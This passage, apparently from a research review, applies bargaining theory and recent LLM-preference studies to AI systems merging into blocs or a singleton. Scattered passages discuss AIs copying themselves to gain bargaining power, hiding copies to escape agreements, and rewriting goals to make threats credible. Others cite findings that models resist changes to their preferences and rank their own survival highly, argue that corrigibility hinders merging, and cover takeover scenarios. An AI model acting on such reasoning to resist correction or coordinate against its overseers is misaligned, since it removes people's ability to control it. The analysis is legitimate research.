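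The loss grows quickly with successive mergers. Suppose ten equal parties must all consent, and they merge one at a time. At each step the bloc counts as one party, so the newcomer gets half. The tenth party gets 1/2 of the prize, the ninth 1/4 and the eighth 1/8. Each of the first two gets 1/512. If all ten had bargained at once, each would have got 1/10.

The lopsided order of merging causes the damage. If eight equal parties first merge into four pairs, then into two blocs of four, and finally into one bloc, each party ends up with 1/8, the same as if all eight had bargained together.

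People who regret joining a bloc can sometimes leave it. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga give the example of national parties in the European Parliament, which may join forces on an issue or act alone. Under the equal-blocs rule, Alice would leave her bloc with Bob because she would get a third of the prize on her own. Even if all ten parties formed one bloc, one member who left would get half the prize instead of a tenth. Parents can't leave a completed merger, so they have to deal with the problem beforehand.

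### Counting the members of a bloc

The obvious remedy is to give a bloc more bargaining power when it has more members. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, show that a few plausible conditions lead to a family of rules in which a group's power is proportional to c^α, where c is the number of members and α is a constant no less than zero. If α is 0, every bloc has the same power and the paradox appears. If α is 1, Alice and Bob's bloc has twice Carol's power and gets two thirds of the prize, so each person again gets a third.

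The following table applies the rule at each step when ten equal parties merge one at a time.

| α | Share of each of the first two | Share of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 2.4% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.2% |

With an α above 1, the advantage passes to the parties that merge early.

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a procedure that works like an α of 1 in this example. In each round, each bloc agrees on its own proposal, and one proposal is drawn at random, with chances proportional to bloc size. The other blocs then accept or reject it. If they reject it, the bargaining either starts again or continues without the bloc that proposed it, which then gets only what it can obtain alone. Alice and Bob's bloc has a two-thirds chance of being drawn, so it gets two thirds of the prize.

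Vidal-Puga tests the procedure on an example in which players can get something without a full agreement. Two of them can make 1 each alone, the third can make about 2.69 alone, and all three together can make about 5.19. When the pair share all their information, they can make 2.5 together. Each can expect 1.219 by bargaining separately and 1.25 by joining. When each has private information, the pair can make only 2 together, the same as they would make apart. Joining then lowers each member's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125 if blocs count equally, but raises it to 1.167 if blocs count by size.

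Vidal-Puga (2012) proved that the paradox disappears under this procedure for every convex game. In a convex game, a newcomer adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it.

It is less clear why Carol would accept such a procedure, since she gets half the prize if blocs count equally. Counting members is also hard when the parties are programs. If having more members brings more bargaining power, an AI could make 98 copies of itself and ask to count as 99 parties. The parties could count only distinct goals, but an AI that expected this could give each copy a slightly different goal.

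### When joining a bloc pays

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gets anything until everyone agrees. It can benefit them when smaller groups can achieve something on their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob could get v together without Carol, while anyone alone gets nothing. Their merged agent would get v plus half of the remaining 1 − v, leaving each parent with (1 + v)/4, which is more than a third if v is above one third. The same threshold appears in *Externalities and Renegotiations in Three-Player Coalitional Bargaining*, which models players who keep bargaining as long as there are gains to make. In that model, the Nash solution holds when every pair is worth less than a third of the whole.

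A bloc can also gain by bargaining with several outsiders over separate matters. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, by Chae and Heidhues, studies two cable television operators in different cities, each negotiating with a local broadcaster. If the operators merge, the new company takes its deal with one broadcaster as given while it negotiates with the other. If that negotiation fails, the company still has the other deal and its two members share the loss, so it can bargain more boldly.

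Suppose each negotiation is over a prize of 1 and everyone has square-root utility. Separate operators would get half the prize in each city, while the merged company would get about 63% in each. With linear utility, the merger would make no difference, because the company would lose the same amount of utility from a failed negotiation whatever else it had. Two AIs that bargain with different outsiders may therefore gain by merging, while two that bargain with the same outsider over one prize may lose.

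#### Members who can still act for themselves

The paradox assumes that the members of a bloc bargain as one party. Imai and Watanabe (2005), in *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, drop this assumption. In their model, players dividing a dollar can first sign contracts for sharing their winnings, but each member continues to make and answer proposals. Everyone ends up in one coalition, and each player gets what they would have got by bargaining alone. The result relies on linear utility and on the members remaining separate negotiators. Parents who want the same protection would therefore have to build an agent that negotiates as though both parents were still there.

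With other utility functions, a bloc can do better than its members could separately. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, gives an example with one player, here called Carol, whose utility is linear in money, and two, Alice and Bob, whose utility is the square root of their money. The Nash solution gives Carol half and Alice and Bob a quarter each, because players with diminishing returns do worse in this kind of bargaining. If Alice and Bob send one representative with square-root utility, they get only a third between them.

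But they can sign a contract that pays Bob in proportion to the square of the pair's total. The square root of a square is the original number, so Bob's utility now rises in direct proportion to that total, and he bargains as hard as Carol does. Since no deal can pass without him, the pair wins two thirds of the prize. If Bob's payment is 0.6 times the square of the total, he gets about 0.27 and Alice 0.40, and both do better than a quarter. (Imai uses a multiplier of one quarter, but that would leave Bob with only 0.11.)

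Parents who design a merged agent have even more freedom than players who sign a contract. They may be tempted to give it a goal that makes it a tough negotiator, and every later partner has the same temptation.

### Threats and the disagreement point

In the Nash solution, two parties who can transfer value freely each get their disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI would each get 40 without a deal and could together make 100 by merging. The deal adds 20, so each gets 50.

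The paperclip AI now builds a weapon. Using it would reduce the thumbtack AI's payoff by 30 and the paperclip AI's by 10. If a failed negotiation leads to an attack, the disagreement payoffs are 30 for the paperclip AI and 10 for the thumbtack AI, and a deal adds 60 to their combined payoff. The paperclip AI gets 60 and the thumbtack AI gets 40, even though the weapon is never used. The difference between the two final payoffs always equals the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat benefits the attacker whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the attacker.

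Each AI therefore has a reason to arm before it merges. If building a weapon uses up 5 of an AI's payoff and only the paperclip AI builds one, the paperclip AI ends up with 55 and the thumbtack AI with 40. If both build one, their disagreement payoffs fall to zero, they split the 100 equally, and each has 45 after subtracting the 5 for its weapon. Building a weapon leaves an AI 5 better off whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built one.

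They could skip the arms race by bargaining as if it had already happened. Two equally capable AIs would then get 50 each and save the cost of the weapons. But if one has a greater capacity for destruction, this method rewards it for weapons it never had to build.

An AI can instead refuse threats, most simply by ignoring any threat that the other side would be worse off carrying out. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) cites a 1989 experimental study by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who argued that a threat to leave a negotiation is credible only if the party making it would do better by leaving than by staying. An attack would give the paperclip AI 30 and an equal split would give it 50, so by this test the thumbtack AI should offer an equal split and expect the paperclip AI to accept. The weakness is that an AI may be able to rewrite its goal so that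 it really would prefer to attack.

The parties could also agree to calculate the disagreement point as though each had left the other alone, which restores 40 each. They would still have to decide what counts as leaving someone alone. A missile strike clearly doesn't, but if one AI claims an asteroid that the other planned to mine, it could be hard to tell whether that is a threat or ordinary competition.

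Or the thumbtack AI could commit itself, in a way that others can check, never to accept less than it would have got without the threat. Like a protective clause, this works best if the paperclip AI sees it before building the weapon, since building it would then waste 5. If the paperclip AI has already committed itself to attack unless it gets 60, the AIs go to war and end up with 30 and 10.

### Threats that need two parties

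With three or more parties, two of them may threaten to leave together. Vohra and Ray extend the Nash solution to this case, using Nash's conditions and a new one about what happens when everybody's payoffs grow. They find that a single party's fallback and a group's fallback affect the deal in different ways.

Each party first gets what it could get alone, its individual fallback, and the three then split the rest equally. If Alice could get 0.3 of the prize alone and the others could get nothing, she would get 0.3 plus a third of the remaining 0.7, or about 0.53. A group's fallback only limits which deals are possible. If Alice and Bob could get 0.6 together, they could threaten to take 0.3 each, but an equal three-way split already gives them a third each, so the threat doesn't change the split.

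If Alice and Bob could get 0.8 together, they would split it equally, and 0.4 each is more than a third. But they leave only if both gain, so Carol needs to satisfy just one of them. The solution gives 0.4 to Alice or Bob and 0.3 to each of the other two. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) also maximises the Nash product, but only over deals in the core, which are deals that no group could improve on for all its members by dividing what it can get on its own. Alice and Bob must then get at least 0.8 between them, so they get 0.4 each and Carol gets 0.2. Vohra and Ray's solution gives Carol more because it counts only threats that the pair would carry out under the same bargaining rule.

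### A cartel that falls short by 0.78

Vohra and Ray then ask whether everyone will end up in one bloc when one bloc's actions affect the others. In one of their examples, three firms sell the same product, and the price is 23 minus the total amount sold. The firms, called Low, Middle and High here, have costs per unit of 1, 3 and 5. When firms form a bloc, only the member with the lowest cost produces, and it pays the others to stay idle.

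| Who has joined together | Profits |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Low 49, Middle 25, High 9 |
| Middle and High | Low 64, the pair 36 |
| Low and High | Middle 36, the pair 64 |
| Low and Middle | High 21.78, the pair 75.11 |
| All three | 121 |

A cartel of all three firms makes the most money. To keep it together, each firm must get at least what it would earn by leaving, given that the other two stay together. They would stay together in every case. If Low leaves, for example, Middle and High earn 36 as a pair, compared with 25 + 9 = 34 apart. Low can therefore claim 64, Middle 36 and High 21.78, which adds up to 121.78. The cartel earns only 121, so it can't satisfy everyone. The firms end up as a pair and an outsider with a combined profit of between 97 and 100, and they lose more than 20 because their claims exceed the total by 0.78. (Their customers are better off, since the price is lower.)

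A firm that leaves the cartel gains because the other two stay together. Suppose instead that all three firms have the same costs, and the highest possible price is 12 above those costs. Each firm earns 9 if all three act separately, a pair acting together earns 16 in total, and all three together earn 36, or 12 each. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would also earn 16, which is more than 12. But the pair would break up, because its members could earn a total of 18 apart. The firm that left would then earn only 9, so it stays, and the pair's instability makes the full cartel more secure.

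The same problem can arise over shared benefits. In Vohra and Ray's example, three countries all benefit when any one of them reduces pollution. If the countries are identical, each gets about 3.46 in a full agreement, but a country that leaves gets about 3.50 because the other two continue to clean up together. So no full agreement is possible, and the countries' total payoff falls from about 10.4 to 9.3.

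Vohra and Ray also consider a case where a merger hurts the outsider. Three identical firms are in a research race, and firms that pool their efforts become much faster. A pair can easily beat the third firm, so all three join together to avoid being left out. But the agreement has to give at least two of them more than a third each, to stop any pair from leaving. The remaining firm gets less, although it is just as good as the others. Repeated merging therefore depends crucially on whether a merger helps or hurts outsiders. They have a reason to hold out if it helps them, but will join, perhaps on bad terms, if it hurts them.

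#### When blocs don't affect one another

Vohra and Ray prove a more encouraging result for cases where a bloc's payoff doesn't depend on what outsiders do. It requires transferable utility, meaning the parties can pass value to one another without loss. The full coalition can always form and is efficient if everyone together can get at least as much as any two separate groups combined, and if each party's bargaining power relative to the others is the same in every group.

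This is surprising because the core can be empty. Suppose any two of Alice, Bob and Carol can get 0.8 together, and all three can get 1. For a deal to be in the core, every pair must get at least 0.8, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 2.4. But that sum counts each person's share twice, so it can't exceed 2. Yet a pair that leaves would split its 0.8 equally. If Alice and Bob have 0.4 each and Carol has 0.2, Carol would gain by leaving with either of them, but neither would gain by joining her, so the agreement holds.

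Without transfers, the result can fail. In another of Vohra and Ray's examples, under every division among three players, some pair would both do better by breaking away, and the third player has no way to compensate them. This could be a problem for AIs whose goals are hard to trade off against each other. The theory also assumes that a breakaway group doesn't then team up with anyone outside the bloc it left.

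### Blocs that continue to bargain

After Middle and High merge completely, they can no longer threaten to compete with each other, as members of a cartel could, and only two parties are left. Low would earn 64 and the merged firm 36 if they stayed apart, but together they could earn 121. If they merge and split the extra 21 equally, both gain, with Low getting 74.5 and the merged firm 46.5.

So complete mergers would make the last step easy but the first step harder. If Low and High merged first, Middle could expect 46.5 as the last to join. If Low and Middle merged first, High could expect about 33.8. The three firms' payoffs from joining last add up to about 155, more than the 121 available. Each would like the other two to merge first, and if all three wait, no merger happens.

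Earlier models of gradual coalition formation support the idea that continued bargaining matters. Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, show that the full coalition always forms if players can keep negotiating after they carry out an agreement. If players must leave the game after carrying one out, the process may end with smaller coalitions. A merged agent that remains within reach of others is like a player that stays in the game, while one that travels to a distant galaxy is more like a player that has left.

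Bargainers who eventually reach full agreement may do so slowly or unfairly. Seidmann and Winter also show that the full coalition can't form in one step if the core is empty. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2022), players make proposals in random order. If any set of blocs would profit from merging, the players reach an agreement without delay, but it may be inefficient and may give identical players different amounts. Montero (2021) finds that choosing proposers at random tends to favour the proposer, while a fixed order tends to favour responders.

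Temporary agreements may help parties get past the first step. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model countries that can't make long-term commitments. If the countries are patient and believe cooperation is possible but difficult, they can reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones. AIs could similarly sign treaties while they negotiate a merger. But if two of them merged permanently in the meantime, they would give up the chance to start again as three separate parties.

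### What to ask for in the first merger

When Bob offers to merge early, Alice often does best to wait for Carol, because bargaining with both at once gives her a third of the prize instead of a quarter. If Carol wants the other two to merge first, Alice and Bob should each ask her for at least a twelfth of the prize, which is what each would lose. Carol gains a sixth from their merger, so she has no reason to give up more than that in total unless the early merger also saves time or money.

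If the later partners are still unknown, waiting isn't possible, and Alice should ask for a share of what the final merger produces, not just a share of what the first merged agent wins. Half of that agent's winnings is 1/2 of the prize if nobody else arrives, but 1/512 after eight more lopsided mergers. With ten equal parties, the first two could build an agent that refuses any deal leaving either of them with less than a tenth. Each later partner would need the same guarantee when it joined, so the bloc of nine would demand nine tenths of the prize when bargaining with the tenth party.

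Such a guarantee has the same weakness as a commitment to resist threats. If the tenth party has already committed to accepting no less than half, all ten get nothing. The first parents also can't know how many partners will come or how much they will bring, so they could set the guarantee too high and prevent a merger that everyone would otherwise have accepted. It would be safer to let the guaranteed share fall as the number of parties grows.

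If the parents each bring their own resources, they can refuse to end up with less than they brought, and the order of merging affects only how they divide the gains. They can also limit the damage by merging with blocs of about their own size, as the eight parties did. This works only if enough blocs grow at the same pace and each prefers a partner of equal size to a smaller one.

Finally, the parents could keep a say in later mergers. *Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, models two groups that divide a fixed surplus, where each group can accept a deal only if a certain majority of its members approve. A group's size doesn't affect its total share, but a higher approval threshold increases that share, because the other side has to satisfy more of the group's members. Alice and Bob could use this by leaving two representatives inside their merged agent, both of whom must approve any merger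 with Carol. The veto could end once that merger was complete, so that it wouldn't block the agent's later actions.

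## Many AI systems that can merge, trade or compete

A future economy might contain millions of AI systems that could merge, trade or compete, some far more powerful than others. Dai's 2008 argument for a singleton would apply to them too, but only if merging takes few resources.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai expected AIs to coordinate much more easily and on a much larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions, and drew two conclusions.

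The economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argued that if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings, so it makes sense to help present institutions survive. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so this effort would probably be futile.

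Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change them. Dai thought that a corrigible AI couldn't merge with one that isn't. If an AI that values paperclips merged with a corrigible partner, the partner's programmers could later delete paperclips from the joint goal. A safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must therefore also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

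### Merging without an explicit utility function

Commenters objected that future AIs may have no explicit utility function. Even if a neural network behaves as though it maximises something, its goal may be spread through the network in a form nobody can write down. In that case, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions may mean little more than saying that humans could.

Dai replied that the parents don't have to write down their utility functions. If they can isolate the parts of their networks that score outcomes, they can build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two scores. They would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights, because the two sets of scores may be on different scales.

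The parents could also negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs, even if neither has an explicit utility function. Dai loosely compared this to two people raising a child. This kind of merger is weaker than the one Dai described in 2008, where both parents could check a single formula. Without a formula, they would have to test how the successor behaves, and such tests can easily miss a value with a small weight.

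Dai also replied that AIs with separable utility functions would outcompete the rest, because they could merge and coordinate better. If they started with a tenth of all resources and grew 1% faster per period than AIs that can't merge, they would have half of all resources after about 221 periods and 99% after about 683. Dai added that AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find merging easier, which would make complicated values less likely to survive.

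Another objection is that software may be worse than humans at keeping agreements. Human bodies make it hard to hide from punishment or stay anonymous, whereas a program can copy itself to other computers. AIs may also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking, so they would be harder for one another to predict. A complete merger prevents broken promises only if no copy of either parent remains. If the thumbtack AI has hidden a copy on another computer, that copy would still pursue only thumbtacks and would not have agreed to the compromise.

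### How quickly the ability might grow

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has argued that the ability to coordinate will increase gradually. Present AIs can't merge, and he expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people. Power would then concentrate slowly, and people could notice the harm and take countermeasures before it became extreme.

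Barnett also argues that agents with different values and unequal power, even strong ones, often do better under a legal system than by fighting. A group that coordinates unusually well internally doesn't necessarily overthrow that system.

Gradual progress can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. Barnett's argument is mainly about what humans will face while they are in charge, and Dai's is about where the process leads, so both could be right. Hanson's retirees would need the laws to last long after the handover.

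### Why competition might preserve variety

Faster growth at the start doesn't guarantee that one kind of AI will take over. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) contrasts a world ruled by one AI, which Millidge calls AI monotheism, with a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs, which he calls AI polytheism. The usual fear about AI polytheism, which he takes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, is that AIs will copy themselves until resources are scarce, and that any AI that spends resources on something other than survival and growth will then lose to one that doesn't.

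Millidge's counterexample is plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. He gives several reasons for this kind of variety in nature. Returns usually diminish, so each further improvement at one thing helps less. Energy is limited, so no organism can be best at everything. Each new species also creates niches for others.

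When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to people banding together against someone who is seizing power.

Suppose AIs of design A earn 1.3 minus A's share of the population, while those of design B earn 1 minus B's share. When each has half, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.5, so A spreads. A stops spreading at 65% of the population, where both earn 0.65. Design B would die out only if the 1.3 were raised to 2 or more.

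This is a good argument against a single design replacing all others, but it gives less reason to expect diverse values. Plankton species survive in different ways, but natural selection has shaped them all to reproduce. Similarly, one merged agent could use design A in some places and design B in others to pursue a single goal.

#### How competition could produce values

Millidge also argues that competition both destroys and creates values. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. It also favoured anger and envy, which lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, and taught them to each generation. AIs in a competitive society might develop similar values.

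He thinks this happens only under certain conditions:

- Power is roughly equal, so that a coalition can restrain any one agent.
- Agents can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating is possible, and agents can act to prevent it.
- Agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best move every time, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

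AIs may not meet all of these conditions. An AI far more powerful than the others would not need to cooperate, although it is much harder to be stronger than all the others combined than to be stronger than any one of them. AIs that could read each other's minds might not need values that deter cheating. Very intelligent AIs might work out exactly when to cooperate without rules. Two AIs that each care about only one product would have less to trade than two humans with many interests.

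Several people who commented on the talk doubted that such values would be worth much. They argued that an AI that cooperates for its own benefit will stop when it no longer benefits, unlike someone who values friendship for its own sake. Others pointed out that AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out, as humans have often done with animals. Millidge agreed that cooperation might exclude humans, and said that competition can produce good values but doesn't always.

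### What changes if agents can merge

Millidge accepts that merging would upset much of this picture, because economics and game theory usually assume that agents stay separate. He argues that the difficulty of coordination limits the size of empires. A pharaoh has to send generals who may want his throne and tax collectors who may keep the taxes, whereas an AI could send copies of itself and stay in close contact with them.

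If these costs disappeared, AIs might combine into what Millidge calls super-minds, much as single cells once combined into animals. The parts could become highly specialised, like liver cells. The whole would think more slowly as it grew, since signals can't travel faster than light. Some parts might start to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do, and the super-mind would need defences against them.

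Millidge thinks super-minds might well end in a singleton, which he calls a fixed point because a world that reaches it is unlikely to leave. But he also considers a looser arrangement modelled on slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then separate again. AIs that merged only for particular tasks could keep their own goals, provided the merged agent dissolved afterwards.

He expects a super-mind to have broader values than an AI that takes over alone. An AI that doesn't care about paperclips has no reason to join a super-mind that cares only about them, so a super-mind can grow only by offering values that many others accept. He suggests that liberalism spread this way, by letting people with different beliefs work together.

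One commenter replied that the parties don't need to share any values. An AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could join a paperclip super-mind if the new goal were 99% paperclips and 1% staples, and both might gain. This is the ordinary weighted merger, so the staple AI may get no staples from its 1% weight unless it also secures a fixed share of the output.

Millidge offers what he calls preliminary thoughts on what humans should do. He suggests that people align as many AIs as possible, so that these AIs can band together against any that aren't aligned. The aligned AIs needn't all have the same values if their values overlap enough. People might also join the AIs' society directly, through devices that connect brains to computers.

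### A patchwork held together by norms

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend a lasting diversity of values on different grounds. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives their own opinions. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of values. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing together a very large quilt of many colours.

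On this view, societies hold together because people have ways of living with disagreement, such as courts, property rights, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Members of a legislature can oppose one another on almost every question and still pass laws. Leibo and colleagues draw four principles for AI from this:

- AI systems should know the context they are working in, since a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant may be wrong for technical support.
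- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use to their own norms.
- The systems should keep learning as those norms change.
- Many overlapping authorities should govern them, from individual users to regulators.

Agents can merge without the convergence that Leibo and colleagues reject. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI never agree about what is valuable, but their merged agent gives weight to both goals. Two communities could therefore disagree forever and still hand everything to one agent. Dai's argument about law is also a challenge to the quilt, because courts and compromise are useful mainly while the parties remain separate.

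Leibo and colleagues expect some AIs to seek power, and think the main risk is that one agent or a tightly knit coalition will gain enough to destabilise the whole system. They propose strengthening institutions so that no part of the system can dominate the rest. To prevent a singleton, this proposal would have to include some control over mergers if merging turned out to be easy.

### Do present models have utility functions?

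The most direct evidence comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether utility functions could describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive $5,000" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two it preferred. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. By default, the method samples about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs.

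They then gave every outcome an average score and a spread, to allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have average scores of 1 and 0 and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time. They tested whether the fitted scores could predict choices left out of the fitting.

For GPT-4o, the scores predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models were generally more predictable, and the largest gave circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility requires.

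Larger models discounted the future in a more human way, steeply at first and then more gently. An agent that discounts this way may revise its plans even before it merges with another. Larger models were also less willing to accept big changes to their own preferences. This fits Bostrom's argument about agents protecting their goals, although the models were only answering questions and didn't have to defend their preferences.

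#### Later criticism

Choices can fit a utility function and still fail to extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-version series and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so the share of comparisons won should never fall from one version to the next.

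On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed this test, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually tell which was better but didn't apply that judgment consistently when comparing either step with something else.

The test is strict, since each point on a curve is based on 20 answers and a single answer can make the whole curve fail. Most curves rose overall. The results don't support the claim that coherence simply increases with size, because GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%. Letting them reason before answering raised these scores to 74.3% and 58.6%, respectively.

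Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a different explanation for inconsistent choices. They asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random errors couldn't explain the choices.

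A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. In the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers, while Qwen 3.6 35B's required the equivalent of about 2.9. The researchers call this a "parliament of thoughts", though they claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

A partner merging with such a model would have to decide which of the model's rankings to use in the joint goal. Averaging the rankings may give a utility function that matches none of them. Keeping them separate would make the model something like Ngo's coalitional agent, with a different member deciding each time.

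An AI that merges on someone's behalf would also need a reliable account of what that person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for estimates such as how much a person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

### Similar values without a merger

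Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted utility functions of different models and found that they became more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect this happens because the models are trained on overlapping data. If so, AIs' values could become more alike before any AIs merge.

How similar the models look depends on the measure. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas and reported correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the value-based decisions of every pair. Correlations that high can hide disagreements over particular questions. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same developer (76.8%) than between models from different developers (72.2%).

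The differences are clearer in hard cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that forced models to choose between two values and led to strong disagreement among them. Models from the same company generally had similar priorities, and Anthropic's Claude models consistently emphasised ethical responsibility.

Minority values may be absent even from a large population of AIs, because many of the AIs may share the same values. If a thousand AIs all came from three original models, they might have only about three sets of values between them, and no merger could add a value missing from all three.

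However, AIs can give similar answers without sharing a goal. Many of the outcomes in the first study are about the model itself, such as stopping an attempt to shut it down. Two AIs that both rank their own survival highly have the same score for that outcome, but each one's preference is for a different AI to survive, so they could compete for the same computer.

### AI agents that bargain

Similar AIs can also have conflicting aims because they work for different people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy or sell, and each agent had $100 of the company's money to spend. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval.

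Anthropic also ran versions in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some people instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. If unequal AIs bargained over the weights in a merged goal, the losing side might accept a poor weight without noticing.

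Negotiating style matters too, although the evidence is mixed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 253 people. Friendly agents reached more deals, but dominant ones gained more from each deal. In Anthropic's smaller experiment, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on its prices once the researchers allowed for the seller's higher asking price. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, which would be harmful in a merger that can't be undone.

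#### Handing a decision to someone else

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may contain the closest experiment to a merger. It tested six models on four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the models played a single round with nothing to help them cooperate, they consistently defected.

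The researchers then added ways to make cooperation worthwhile. One was a mediator that published its plan and let players delegate their decision to it. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and, if only one delegates, defects for that player. Delegating then gives a player a payoff of 2 if the other player also delegates, and never less than defecting would.

Mediators and binding contracts worked best. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. In a simulated population where successful agents became more common, all these arrangements produced more cooperation, which supports Millidge's claim that competition can favour it.

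Agents can also make their promises credible by showing their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played by submitting programs that could read each other's source code before choosing a move. Such methods weaken Dai's case for merging, because anything that makes it easier to verify a merged agent may also make it easier to enforce a contract between separate agents. Easy coordination leads to a singleton only if agents still do better by merging than by trading.

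#### Coalitions and compromises

Experiments on coalitions are less common and deal with narrower questions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models how agents sort themselves into groups for a task until no agent would gain by switching groups. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), simulated agents vote on whether to replace the status quo with a compromise proposed by a mediator, and coalition members keep their own ideals even when they agree on a position.

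A mediator may also favour the strongest side. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who used 2,225 records from the European Parliament and found that models drafting a consensus favoured the positions of dominant parties unless someone steered them. If two parents let such a model draft their joint goal, a minority value could lose weight before the bargaining began.

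None of these experiments tests a merger of goals. The agents trade, delegate a decision or join a group, but each keeps its own goals afterwards. The experiments also don't follow a coalition through a series of further mergers.

Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens with varied backgrounds and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the distribution of the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Dai's reply about joint successors requires that developers can put a compromise between many preferences into a neural network without writing out a utility function, and this experiment suggests that they can. But the simulated citizens had no resources to hand over and couldn't refuse the result. The reported score also measures agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show whether the trained model kept anything that only a few citizens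 wanted.

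## Civilisations separated by cosmic distances

Physics limits how long a series of mergers could be, because every merger needs a partner within reach and the expansion of the universe is moving possible partners farther apart.

### How soon expanding civilisations would meet

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. No new grabby civilisation can start in occupied space. The model doesn't specify what happens when two of them meet, so they could fight, keep a border or merge.

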